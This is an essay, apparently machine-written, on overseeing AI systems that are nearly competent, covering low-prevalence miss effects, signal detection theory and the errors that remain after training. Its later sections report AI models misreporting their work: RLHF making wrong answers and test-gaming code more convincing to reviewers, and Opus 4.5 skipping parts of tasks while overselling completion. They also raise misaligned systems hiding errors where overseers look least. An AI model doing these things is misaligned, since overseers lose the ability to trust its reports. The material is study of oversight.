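# Human oversight of AI systems that are nearly but not fully competent at a task

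## What it means to be nearly competent, and what oversight involves

Human oversight of AI is the work people do to find and correct an AI system's errors, ideally before they do harm. AI companies tell their customers to check what chatbots produce, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets the article as requiring a human who can override the system, not just one who is present. Lawmakers have since postponed the first of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

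Some researchers think oversight works worst on systems that are almost good enough. The worry goes back to a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge on automated industrial plants. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh raise it again for AI agents, which are systems that take a goal, plan the steps and carry them out with software tools. They write that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people get complacent and failures become harder to notice. This is plausible, but whether it is true depends on how one defines "almost good enough" and "harder".

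### Nearly competent at what?

A system is nearly competent at a task if it is right often enough that people use it by default, but its errors are frequent and serious enough that its work still needs checking. Its error rate, q, is the share of its outputs that are wrong in a way that matters. The error rate alone doesn't determine whether a system is nearly competent, because that also depends on how serious the errors are.

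In *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on how to measure the time that AI saves, Lijo (2026) calculates that a tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with (1,800 minutes saved, divided by three errors). If the task is a letter to a customer, and a wrong price in it leads to five hours of phone calls and refunds, three errors take 900 minutes. The firm then saves time even if nobody checks the letters, and a quick reader who caught most of the errors would save it more. If the task is a contract, and a wrong clause takes a lawyer a working week to fix, say 2,400 minutes, the firm loses 7,200 minutes to save 1,800. The tool is therefore nearly competent at letters but incompetent at contracts, even though its error rate is the same. Lijo declines to set a standard penalty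 for an error, arguing that a wrong figure in a board memo and a wrong colour on a slide do not deserve the same one.

Near-competence is easy to confuse with some related problems. The easiest to distinguish from it is that of a system that plainly fails. Its users expect errors, so they read everything closely or do the work themselves without being reminded to be careful.

Overseeing a nearly competent system is different from overseeing one that is better than its overseer. Researchers call the latter problem "scalable oversight", which Samuel Bowman and colleagues defined in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task needs (quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). The overseer of such a system might study an error for an hour without recognising it, whereas the overseer of a nearly competent system would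 usually recognise the error if she looked properly at the right place, but she may not look. The two problems can occur together, as when a coding agent writes better code than its reviewer but still makes an occasional mistake that the reviewer would spot if she looked.

A capable system may also not be trying to do what its users asked. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who set out his use of the word "alignment" in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is aligned in its intentions if it is trying to do what we want, and misaligned if it is not. An aligned system can still make mistakes, but where they occur does not depend on where an overseer looks. A system working against her could put its errors where she checks least, so her success at catching honest mistakes would be weak evidence that she could catch sabotage.

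It can be hard to tell from outside whether a failure comes from ordinary error or misalignment. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split a model's errors into a part that varies randomly between runs and a part that is consistent. How the random part changed with model size depended on the experiment, and they think size alone is unlikely to remove it. They expect AI systems to cause some industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, and less often to pursue a wrong goal consistently. That is some reason to take ordinary error seriously even if one worries mostly about misalignment. But a consistent error need not come from a bad goal, since a system that has learned the wrong tax rate will also get it wrong every time.

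### Ability is uneven

An AI system's errors often fall on tasks that don't look hard, which makes the system harder to oversee. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) gives the best-known demonstration, a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and the model GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants who had it finished 12.2% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better work. For a separate group, the researchers chose a business problem that resembled the consultants' normal work but that the model handled badly. Without AI, 84% of consultants got it right. With AI the figure was 71%, and it was 60% among those who had also received an introduction to writing prompts. The "jagged frontier" is the boundary between what the model can and cannot do, and tasks that look equally difficult to a person can lie on opposite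 sides of it.

Recent models can do much more than GPT-4 could, but the boundary of their abilities remains jagged. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts were grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they got credit only for answering a whole family correctly across repeated runs. These figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Still, when a model solves one puzzle and fails a close variant, an overseer has very little basis for predicting its errors.

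Because q is an average, it can mislead the person who relies on it. The economist Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, illustrates this with a bridge of alternating short and long spans, in which the long ones sag. If the spans are 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. Someone walking across spends four-fifths of the walk on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports halves every span, but the walker still spends four-fifths of the way on the longer, weaker ones. In Gans's model, better systems make fewer errors, but the errors are no more evenly spread, and a test that weights every span equally understates the risk users face. The model assumes that users cannot see where the supports are. Users who learn which tasks to keep away from the system do better.

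Two systems with the same q can therefore require quite different amounts of oversight. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an accuracy score cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on certain known tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. An overseer can route the known tasks to a person and leave the rest to the first agent, but she has to check everything the second one does. Across the 15 models tested in the paper, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which includes giving the same result twice and signalling when a failure is likely.

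### Oversight before, during and after

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as the deliberate activity of monitoring a system and intervening when needed. The overseer is whoever is responsible for this, and may be the system's user, a specialist who reviews its work, or an engineer who watches for trends over weeks without looking at individual cases.

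Before the system starts, the overseer can restrict which files it may touch, set it a budget or review its plan, which Passi and Singh call steering. While it runs, she can watch and halt it, or require it to stop for approval before certain steps. Afterwards, she can audit the result and the record of how the system produced it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every action of an agent on a long task, and recommends combining approval points, monitoring and batch review, with the most attention on actions that are risky or hard to undo.

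Newer AI systems give overseers more to check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the overseer of an older system typically had one output to judge, such as a risk score. Generated text or code often has no single right answer to compare it against, and an agent adds intermediate steps that arrive faster than anyone can read them. Passi and Singh give an example in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Anyone auditing the answer would have had 7,230 words to read.

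Checking only the final output takes less work, but it can miss problems. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have computed an average for each fly and then averaged across flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the results fell within tolerance and passed the automatic check. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went through the steps. Whether it counts as an error depends on what the output is for. The result was good enough for someone who needed only that number, but not for a scientist who meant to rely on the method. Measuring q therefore requires first deciding what "wrong in a way that matters" means for the task.

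### Counting the errors that get through

The overseer's catch rate, s, is the share of the system's errors that she finds. An error she misses is an escaped error. If a share q of the system's outputs are wrong, escaped errors make up a share q(1 − s) of all outputs. This notation follows Lijo and leaves out the harm an overseer does when she "corrects" something that was right, which Gaube and colleagues rightly count as part of how well oversight works.

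In a hypothetical example, two systems each produce 1,000 outputs, and an overseer spends five minutes on every one. The example shows the pattern that people worry about, in which the better system makes a tenth as many errors and the overseer catches a smaller share of them.

| | Weaker system | Nearly competent system |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, q | 30% | 3% |
| Catch rate, s | 80% | 40% |
| Errors made | 300 | 30 |
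| Errors caught | 240 | 12 |
| Escaped errors | 60 | 18 |
| Checking time per caught error | about 21 minutes | about 417 minutes |

In the right-hand column, the overseer is half as likely to catch any given error, so oversight is harder in that sense.

If the claim is that each caught error takes more time, it is also true, and by a larger factor. She spends 5,000 minutes on checking in both cases, but catches 240 errors with the weaker system and only 12 with the better one, which is nearly seven hours per caught error. Most of this increase comes from there being fewer errors to find. Even if she had still caught 80% of them, each catch would have taken about 208 minutes. Seven hours is also more than the five that would have been lost to a wrong price in the customer letter, so on those letters this overseer would do better to stop reading or to find a quicker way of checking. *The Checking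 Problem* (2026), which is about regulated firms, similarly argues that the cost of checking, more than the frequency of error, may decide whether a firm can use a system at all.

But people often mean something stronger, that more errors get through than with a worse system. That is false in this example, where 18 errors escape instead of 60. It could not be true at this error rate, because the better system makes only 30 errors in total, so even an overseer who missed them all would let through half as many as before. The stronger claim holds only if the share of errors the overseer misses, 1 − s, grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. Suppose the error rate fell only to 10%, a third of the weaker system's, while the share she missed rose from 20% to 70%, three and a half times as much. She would then let 70 errors through, 10 more than with the weaker system. Whether real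 catch rates fall that far is an empirical question that the first two claims do not settle.

The number of escaped errors per thousand outputs also doesn't account for severity or volume. Rabanser and colleagues measure how bad failures are separately from how often they happen. If the 18 errors that escape from the better system did, on average, more than about three and a third times as much damage as the 60 from the other system, they would do more damage in total. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a hypothetical review agency whose screening improves until it makes half as many mistakes per application, while AI tools triple the number of applications it receives. Harmful approvals then rise by half, although each decision is more reliable. The same could happen here, since people give more work to systems that do it well. If the nearly competent system's owners used it for 4,000 outputs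 instead of 1,000, with the same error rate and catch rate, 72 errors would get through.

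## Why rare errors are missed more often

For two decades, psychologists have measured drops in detection like that of the hypothetical overseer, who caught 80% of a weak system's errors but only 40% of a better one's. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target, so for someone checking an AI system's work, it is the error rate, q. The effect appears even when people can look at each case for as long as they like.

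Missing errors because they are rare is easy to confuse with two other problems. The vigilance decrement is a decline in attention the longer someone keeps watch. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines automation complacency as monitoring an automated system less often than one should and missing its failures as a result. Crosman (2026) reports in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders have begun to worry about complacency in staff who check AI models that are right most of the time.

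Suppose an overseer reads 100 AI-written letters in a day, and three contain errors. The vigilance decrement means that she catches fewer errors at four in the afternoon than at nine in the morning. Complacency means that she skims the letters because she trusts the system, and would read a colleague's more closely. The low-prevalence effect means that she catches a smaller share of the errors than she would if thirty letters were wrong, even at the same hour and with the same author.

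The low-prevalence effect and lapses in vigilance are related but separable. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, gave 141 students a search task with rare targets and a separate 15-minute test of sustained attention. The scores had a correlation of 0.29, so differences in vigilance accounted for only about 8% of the variation in how well people searched. Complacency is harder to separate from the low-prevalence effect when people review an AI system's work, because a low error rate, such as 3%, both makes errors rare and gives the overseer a good reason to trust the system.

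### Tools, tumours and blood cells

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people with no special training to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The pictures had some of the overlap and ambiguity of luggage X-rays (Wolfe, 2016, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*), and each stayed on the screen until the searcher chose to move on. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did (Kunar, 2022, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*).

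As prevalence fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate more than quadrupled, but people missed fewer tools in total. Per thousand pictures, they missed 35 tools at 50% prevalence, 16 at 10% and 3 at 1%. So the experiment supports the claim that any given error is harder to catch when errors are rare, but not the claim that more errors get through in total.

Some of the misses may have been slips of the finger. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that people who have got used to pressing "absent" often press it too fast, notice the mistake at once, and correct it if allowed. If that explained the effect, it would be much less worrying, since an overseer can usually reverse a decision. But both Kunar and Peltier & Becker report that later experiments still found the effect when people could correct their answers.

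The best evidence on experts comes from a hospital. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing that it was a study, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six radiologists found seven and at least one found each of the other eight, so the missed cancers were visible on the mammograms.

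The two settings differed in more than prevalence, because the first was clinical work and the second was an experiment. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed to be real. For the difference in setting to explain the result, people would have to perform worse at their actual job than on a test, which is possible but would need some explanation.

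Researchers have found the same pattern in newly trained airport screeners and in specialists who read cervical smears. Players of a mobile game about screening luggage found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. These were different items, so some of the gap may come from how easy they were to recognise. Still, it suggests that people respond to the rarity of each kind of target as well as to the overall rate. If so, an overseer's problem is worse than one would expect from q. For example, a system may be wrong in 3% of its outputs but quote a figure in the wrong currency only once in several thousand.

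The most recent large study is about people who label AI training data. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) first reanalyse experiments from 2021 in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blasts" and other cells. The researchers told the students the percentage of blasts in each block of images. In blocks with 10% blasts, the students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average.

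Adding reviewers did not help. When Epping and colleagues took the majority verdict of seven students, the group missed more blasts than the average student did. Majority voting makes detection worse when each reviewer catches less than half of the errors. If three independent reviewers each catch an error 48.9% of the time, at least two of them catch it only 48.4% of the time, and the figure keeps falling as the group grows. If one reviewer's objection were enough, the three would catch about 87% of errors, but they would also raise more false alarms, and the gain would be smaller in practice because real reviewers tend to miss the same things.

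Their second study was a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app that pays prizes for labelling medical images. Blasts always made up 20% of the images that needed labels. A third of the images people saw had known answers and came with feedback, and the researchers set the share of blasts among these to either 20% or 50%. With 20%, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts among the images that needed labels. With 50%, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

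How often people missed a blast depended on how common blasts were among the other images they saw. Their responses also made sense under the rules, because prizes depended only on the images with known answers. When half of those were blasts, saying "blast" more readily improved their chances of winning.

### Stopping sooner and looking in the wrong places

Psychologists have proposed three mechanisms. The simplest is that people stop searching sooner. If nearly every bag is harmless, a screener learns that a quick look is usually enough, and she stops before she has checked the whole bag. Kunar describes eye-tracking work in which people made fewer eye movements when targets were rare, and more often failed to look at the target at all. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, radiologists' eyes never settle near more than a third of the cancers they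 miss. Differences between people also fit this explanation. In Peltier and Becker's experiment, people who typically searched longer before answering "absent" were more accurate on rare targets, with a correlation of 0.79.

Making people search for longer has mostly not solved the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) notes that the effect persisted when researchers forced people to wait before answering, when they showed the display in two halves, and when they used an eye tracker to point out areas people had not yet looked at. Perhaps people who are forced to wait don't use the extra time to search.

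A second mechanism is weaker guidance of attention. People searching for red scissors look at red things first, but this pull seems to be weaker for targets they seldom meet. Becker and colleagues tested this by mixing in extra trials with known targets and feedback, a method that can also serve as a remedy. People then found more of the rare targets. In a later experiment, eye tracking showed that people inspected no more items than before, but the items they inspected shared more features with the target they had been shown often. This suggests that the improvement came from better guidance rather than more patient searching, although people in the earlier experiment had taken slightly longer to answer "absent" (about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8). An overseer who has recently caught several wrong prices will presumably look harder at prices, but no harder at dates.

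### Asking for more evidence

The remaining mechanism is that when targets are rare, people want more evidence before they call something a target, even when they are looking at the right spot. Becker and colleagues describe a demonstration of this. One group of researchers asked people to pick the item that most resembled a target, instead of asking whether a target was present, and the low-prevalence effect disappeared. Another group then also had people decide whether the item they had picked really was a target, and the effect came back.

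Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, shows why this happens and how large the effect should be. Suppose an overseer checks an output and forms an impression of how wrong it looks, represented by a number, x. Correct outputs sometimes look odd and wrong ones sometimes look fine, so x varies. For correct outputs, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For wrong outputs, the distribution has the same spread but a mean of d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). d′ is her sensitivity, or how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. She flags every output for which x is above her decision criterion, c. Her catch rate, s, is the share of wrong outputs she flags, and her false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs she flags.

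Where should she put the criterion? Before she looks, the odds that an output is wrong are q/(1 − q). Her impression multiplies those odds by how much more likely x is for a wrong output than for a correct one, which for these two curves is exp(d′x − d′²/2). Let a miss cost k times as much as a false alarm. She should flag the output if the updated odds, multiplied by k, are greater than one. Solving for x gives the best criterion:

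c = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − q)/(kq)]

As errors become rarer, the logarithm grows and the criterion rises. The results below are for an overseer with d′ = 2 who sets the criterion optimally.

| Error rate, q | Cost of a miss, in false alarms (k) | Criterion, c | Catch rate, s | Escaped errors per 1,000 outputs | False alarms per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.0 | 84% | 79 | 79 |
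| 10% | 1 | 2.1 | 46% | 54 | 16 |
| 1% | 1 | 3.3 | 10% | 9 | fewer than 1 |
| 1% | 10 | 2.1 | 44% | 6 | 16 |
| 1% | 99 | 1.0 | 84% | 2 | 157 |

In the first three rows, the catch rate falls from 84% to 10%, although the overseer never gets tired, bored or careless and her ability to tell errors from correct work stays the same. At an error rate of 1%, almost everything that looks slightly wrong is fine, so an overseer who considers missed errors and false alarms equally bad is right to let most of it pass. Evans and colleagues use the example "Was that a flying saucer? Probably not" to make the same point.

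The last two rows show that the overseer can get the catch rate back by giving more weight to misses, but she also raises more false alarms. Going from k = 1 to k = 99 catches about seven more errors per thousand outputs and produces about 157 more false alarms, or 21 for each extra error caught. Whether that is a good trade depends on the work. If a wrong price in a customer letter wastes five hours and a false alarm wastes three minutes of rereading, a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The overseer should then behave roughly as in the last row, and the rarity of errors would not justify catching only 10% of them.

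Real people do seem to move their criterion. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found that prevalence affected the criterion and the time people took to answer "absent", but not d′. The blood-cell study suggests that people had noticed signs of cancer that they didn't act on. When Epping and colleagues combined the yes-or-no verdicts of nine people who had seen 20% blasts in the feedback images, the combined verdicts missed 28% of blasts. Another group gave probabilities instead. When the researchers averaged nine of these at a time and corrected them for being systematically too low, misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms at only about 3%.

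I doubt that a shift in criterion explains everything, though. In the session with many cancers, the mammogram readers missed 12% of cancers and raised false alarms on 27% of healthy cases, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.8. If only their criterion had changed in the clinic, where they missed 30% of cancers, their false alarm rate should have fallen to about 10%, but it was 20%. With 50 healthy cases, the difference is five mammograms and could be chance, but it is also what I would expect if they had searched less thoroughly as well.

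People also may not weigh misses as heavily as they should. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes an experiment in which people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward. When reward and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect. This suggests that it helps to tell overseers how serious an error would be, but not as much as it should.

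### From pictures to reports and code

Most of these experiments involve finding a letter or a shape on a screen, so their results may not apply to reviewing a report or a code change. A searcher looking for a T knows what a T looks like and recognises one as soon as she looks at it. An error in a report has no particular appearance. It might be a plausible but false number, or a missing paragraph, and the overseer may have to look something up to recognise it. The overseer can also do things that the searcher can't, such as running the code.

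How well findings from visual search carry over to AI oversight depends on the mechanism. The argument that people need stronger evidence to flag an error when errors are rare applies to any judgement in which wrong things sometimes look right. The labelling experiments show the effect even though people judged one cell at a time and had little to search. Rarity should do more damage when errors are harder to recognise. With equal costs and an error rate of 10%, the ideal overseer catches 46% of errors if d′ is 2, but under 5% if d′ is 1. Stopping early should carry over as well, since looking up a source takes more effort than moving one's eyes. I am least confident that guidance carries over, because it depends on targets having features in common.

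When people judge ambiguous items one at a time without being told whether they were right, they sometimes do the opposite of what the low-prevalence effect predicts. As threatening faces become rarer, for instance, they start to count milder ones as threatening. Overseers of AI often get little feedback, so some may respond to a better system by flagging trivial problems. But the students who missed half the blasts also got no feedback in the main part of their experiment. They may have become stricter about what they called a blast because they knew what share of the cells were blasts.

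In a study cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted. The study did not vary how common the errors were, so it doesn't show whether rarity made them harder to catch.

Some experiments on older kinds of automation varied how often the system failed. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes one in which people detected more of the failures when the system was less reliable. Even then, they did worse than people who did the task by hand, which suggests that people are somewhat less likely to catch errors when a machine does the work, however often it fails.

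*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the situation of someone checking an AI's recommendations. In it, 193 people chose uncrewed vehicles for 120 simulated missions, with advice from a program that was reliable either 65% or 90% of the time. They had to decide both whether to follow the advice and whether the information behind it was accurate. With the more reliable program they were faster and more accurate overall, but more prone to accept wrong advice. Showing them more of the program's reasoning stopped them from rejecting good advice from the 65% program, but not from accepting bad advice from the 90% one. The paper also describes an earlier experiment with simulated drone swarms. People in that experiment accepted advice without verifying it more often when it was 90% reliable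 than when it was 70% reliable, which looks like stopping the search early.

Overseers may miss errors for reasons other than overreliance or mind wandering. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports that people rely more on more reliable aids, but by less than the added reliability warrants. In one ship-steering experiment it cites, an aid was right 87% of the time, but people followed it only 71% of the time. People who reject advice this often can still miss errors, because they may reject good advice and accept bad advice. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that mind wandering did not depend on how reliable the automation was, though it studied only 16 people and could easily have missed a modest effect.

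These experiments show that people catch fewer of a machine's failures when it fails less often, with both numerical advice and pictures. But a program that is wrong 10% of the time still fails far more often than the 1% rate at which the search experiments found the highest miss rates. And because errors become rarer as a machine becomes more reliable, we can't tell from these experiments whether people missed errors because they trusted the machine or because they had seen few errors.

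None of these studies had people review AI-written reports or code at several different error rates. Lijo ran a similar experiment with an AI model as the reviewer. When the model was told the true error rate, it checked fewer lines of a draft if errors were rarer, and it missed a larger share of them. All the extra misses came from checking less. In the 20 reviews where the model looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure every time. Lijo's prompt set a penalty for each lookup and each missed error, so the model may simply have been calculating how much checking was worthwhile. Lijo states that the result is not direct evidence about people.

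## Why the errors that remain look right

The errors that a good system still makes may be harder to recognise than those of a poor one. An overseer could then catch a smaller share of them, even if their rarity had no effect on her.

Developers test a system, look at what went wrong, and train it not to repeat those errors. Many systems also check their own drafts. A coding agent, for example, may run its code and fix whatever crashes before anyone sees it. The errors that remain are those that got past all of these checks. The overseer then looks for much the same signs as the developers did, such as crashes, contradictions and odd figures, so she catches a smaller share of the errors than she would if those checks hadn't been done.

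Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 customer letters. Seventy are easy to spot, such as a name spelt two ways, and the overseer catches 90% of them. Thirty are hard, such as a plausible but outdated price, and she catches 20% of those. She finds 63 easy errors and 6 hard ones, so her catch rate is 69%. The developer then removes 60 of the easy errors. Of the 40 errors that remain, the overseer finds 9 easy ones and 6 hard ones, so her catch rate falls to 37.5% even though she reads as carefully as before.

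The size of the fall depends on which errors the developer removes. In every row of this table after the first, 60 errors have gone:

| Errors removed | Errors left | Caught | Catch rate, s | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 69 | 69% | 31 |
| 60 easy | 40 | 15 | 37.5% | 25 |
| 42 easy, 18 hard | 40 | about 28 | 69% | about 12 |
| 30 easy, 30 hard | 40 | 36 | 90% | 4 |

If the developer removes the same proportion of visible and hard-to-spot errors, the catch rate doesn't change. If the developer removes all the hard-to-spot errors, the catch rate rises to 90%. So a better system is harder to review only if the improvement removed a larger share of the visible errors than of the hard-to-spot ones.

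When it does, the error rate is a poor guide to progress. Removing 60 easy errors cuts q from 10% to 4%, but escaped errors fall only from 31 to 25, because the overseer would have caught 54 of those 60 anyway. As long as she is as good as before at spotting each remaining error, removing errors can't increase the number that escape or push her catch rate below 20%, her rate on the hard errors. If an overseer does worse than that, something else must be lowering her catch rate, and the rarity of errors is an obvious candidate.

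### Do people and AI systems find the same things hard?

The argument assumes that developers can fix the errors they notice, and that people tend to miss the same errors that the system's own checks miss. Humanity's First Exam gives some reason to doubt both assumptions. Kelly and colleagues collected elementary mistakes that people had shared on social media after the release of new models. They then wrote new questions of the same kinds, and kept only those that people can solve with common sense and that would make a leading model look absurd if it got them wrong.

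Developers almost certainly noticed the mistakes that became jokes on social media, yet their models still make similar ones, many involving pictures. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31% of the wrong answers misjudged a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% miscounted objects. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Good systems therefore still make some errors that almost anyone would spot by looking at the picture.

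An error that is absurd to someone who looks at the picture may look fine to someone who reads only the answer. If a model reports that three mugs have no steam when four have none, nothing about the sentence seems wrong. A reviewer has to count the mugs to find the mistake, which takes seconds. The same is true of an invoice total that a model copied from the wrong column. How many of these errors an overseer catches depends mostly on whether they check the source.

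Puzzles give a rough idea of how far people and models struggle with the same things. *CREATE* (2026) compared people with eleven models on puzzles that ask for a concept linking several pictures. In one comparison, 39 of the 80 puzzles were solved by at least one model, and 30 of those (77%) were also solved by at least one participant. Of the 41 puzzles that every model missed, 26 (63%) were solved by at least one participant. So the puzzles that every model missed were somewhat harder for people too, but people still solved most of them. Models also tended to do worse on puzzles that participants rated as harder, but the correlation was only about 0.33. These figures overstate how well a single overseer would do, since they count a puzzle as solved if any participant solved it. But recognising a wrong answer is often easier than finding the right one.

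The idea that good systems make errors that look right has better support. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch puzzles in which a single word has to fit several clues. When two strong models gave a wrong answer, it usually fitted one or two clues but not the rest, and the best human solver made the same kind of mistake. A reviewer who checked such an answer against only one clue could easily accept it. A much weaker model was plainly not up to the task, so a reviewer would have had less trouble spotting its errors. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the researchers sorted the answers by hand and tested only three models.

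An overseer of a good system should therefore expect some errors that are hard to recognise even when she looks straight at them, and some silly ones that she can't detect from the finished text alone. The selection argument is strongest for the first kind. It applies to the second only if she reviews as an automatic grader does, reading the answer but not the source.

### Training on human approval

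Training can also change what the remaining errors look like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If the raters can't tell a convincing wrong answer from a correct one, the wrong answer scores just as well and may be easier to produce.

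Training that makes errors harder to spot is potentially worse than training that removes the visible ones. In the earlier example of the overseer with 100 errors, if training removes none of them but makes 20 of the easy ones hard to spot, she faces 50 easy errors and 50 hard ones. She catches 45 of the easy errors and 10 of the hard ones, so she misses 45 in total instead of 31, even though the system is wrong as often as before.

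*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared the outputs of two models before and after RLHF. Both models were small even for the time. One answered questions about long passages and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but the share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points.

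The researchers also measured how often people accepted a wrong output, using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Subtracting those figures from 100% gives the catch rate:

| Task and source of the reward | Catch rate before RLHF | Catch rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, human judgements on the same task | 59% | 35% |
| Questions, general preferences between chatbots | 53% | 30% |
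| Programs, passing two simple tests | 70% | 52% |

The questions were the same, so harder questions can't explain these falls. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain them either. People used their full three minutes on the answers in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds versus 540).

In a pilot study, reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues imitated them by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests. In one case, its program passed every test the reviewers wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set. The trained model's code was also more tangled, which led reviewers to rely more on their tests. Many reviewers usually looked first for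 code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model made fewer such mistakes. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often.

The question-answering results have not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they consider major bugs in the code. According to their full write-up, the code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the right answer. They re-ran the version that used general preferences between chatbots. With a newer model and some minor fixes, the misleading behaviour disappeared. Once they had also fixed the major bugs, training appeared to make the model much more accurate.

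They re-ran only that one version, and they do not question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their result makes the claim narrower, and arguably more plausible. A model that isn't given the relevant part of the passage can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its score only by being persuasive. If it is given that part, it can raise its score by reading it instead. If that holds more widely, convincing errors should be most common on tasks that are beyond the system or that its graders can't check. A nearly competent system will do some of these tasks alongside many that it does well.

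### Unfinished work that looks finished

The more recent complaints concern much more capable systems. In April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described his experience with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He had used them mostly for long, difficult tasks, often with little supervision. He thought AI systems were improving faster at making their work look good than at the work itself.

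For a small research project, he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published result and try some variations on it. The model often skipped substantial parts without reporting it. On large tasks, its reports tended to list many things it had done, sometimes with neat tick marks, and to leave out or play down what was missing. The missing parts were usually the trickier ones, where a reader couldn't immediately tell whether the model had done them.

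Greenblatt also asked separate copies of the AI to review the work. This helped, but some write-ups led the reviewer to credit the model with things it hadn't achieved. The reviewer occasionally did so even when he had told it to look for exactly that kind of cheating. Runs that cheated tended to accomplish less but look better, so someone who chose between runs by reading the write-ups could pick the worse ones.

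These are one experienced user's impressions, and he acknowledges their limits. He expected far fewer such problems in ordinary programming, where a person works closely with the model. Some people told him that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, oversold its work less, and he found Opus 4.6 significantly better than Opus 4.5 at finishing tasks. He estimated about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would almost vanish, on tasks as hard for the new models as his were for the old ones. He thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it.

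### Unable, or not trying?

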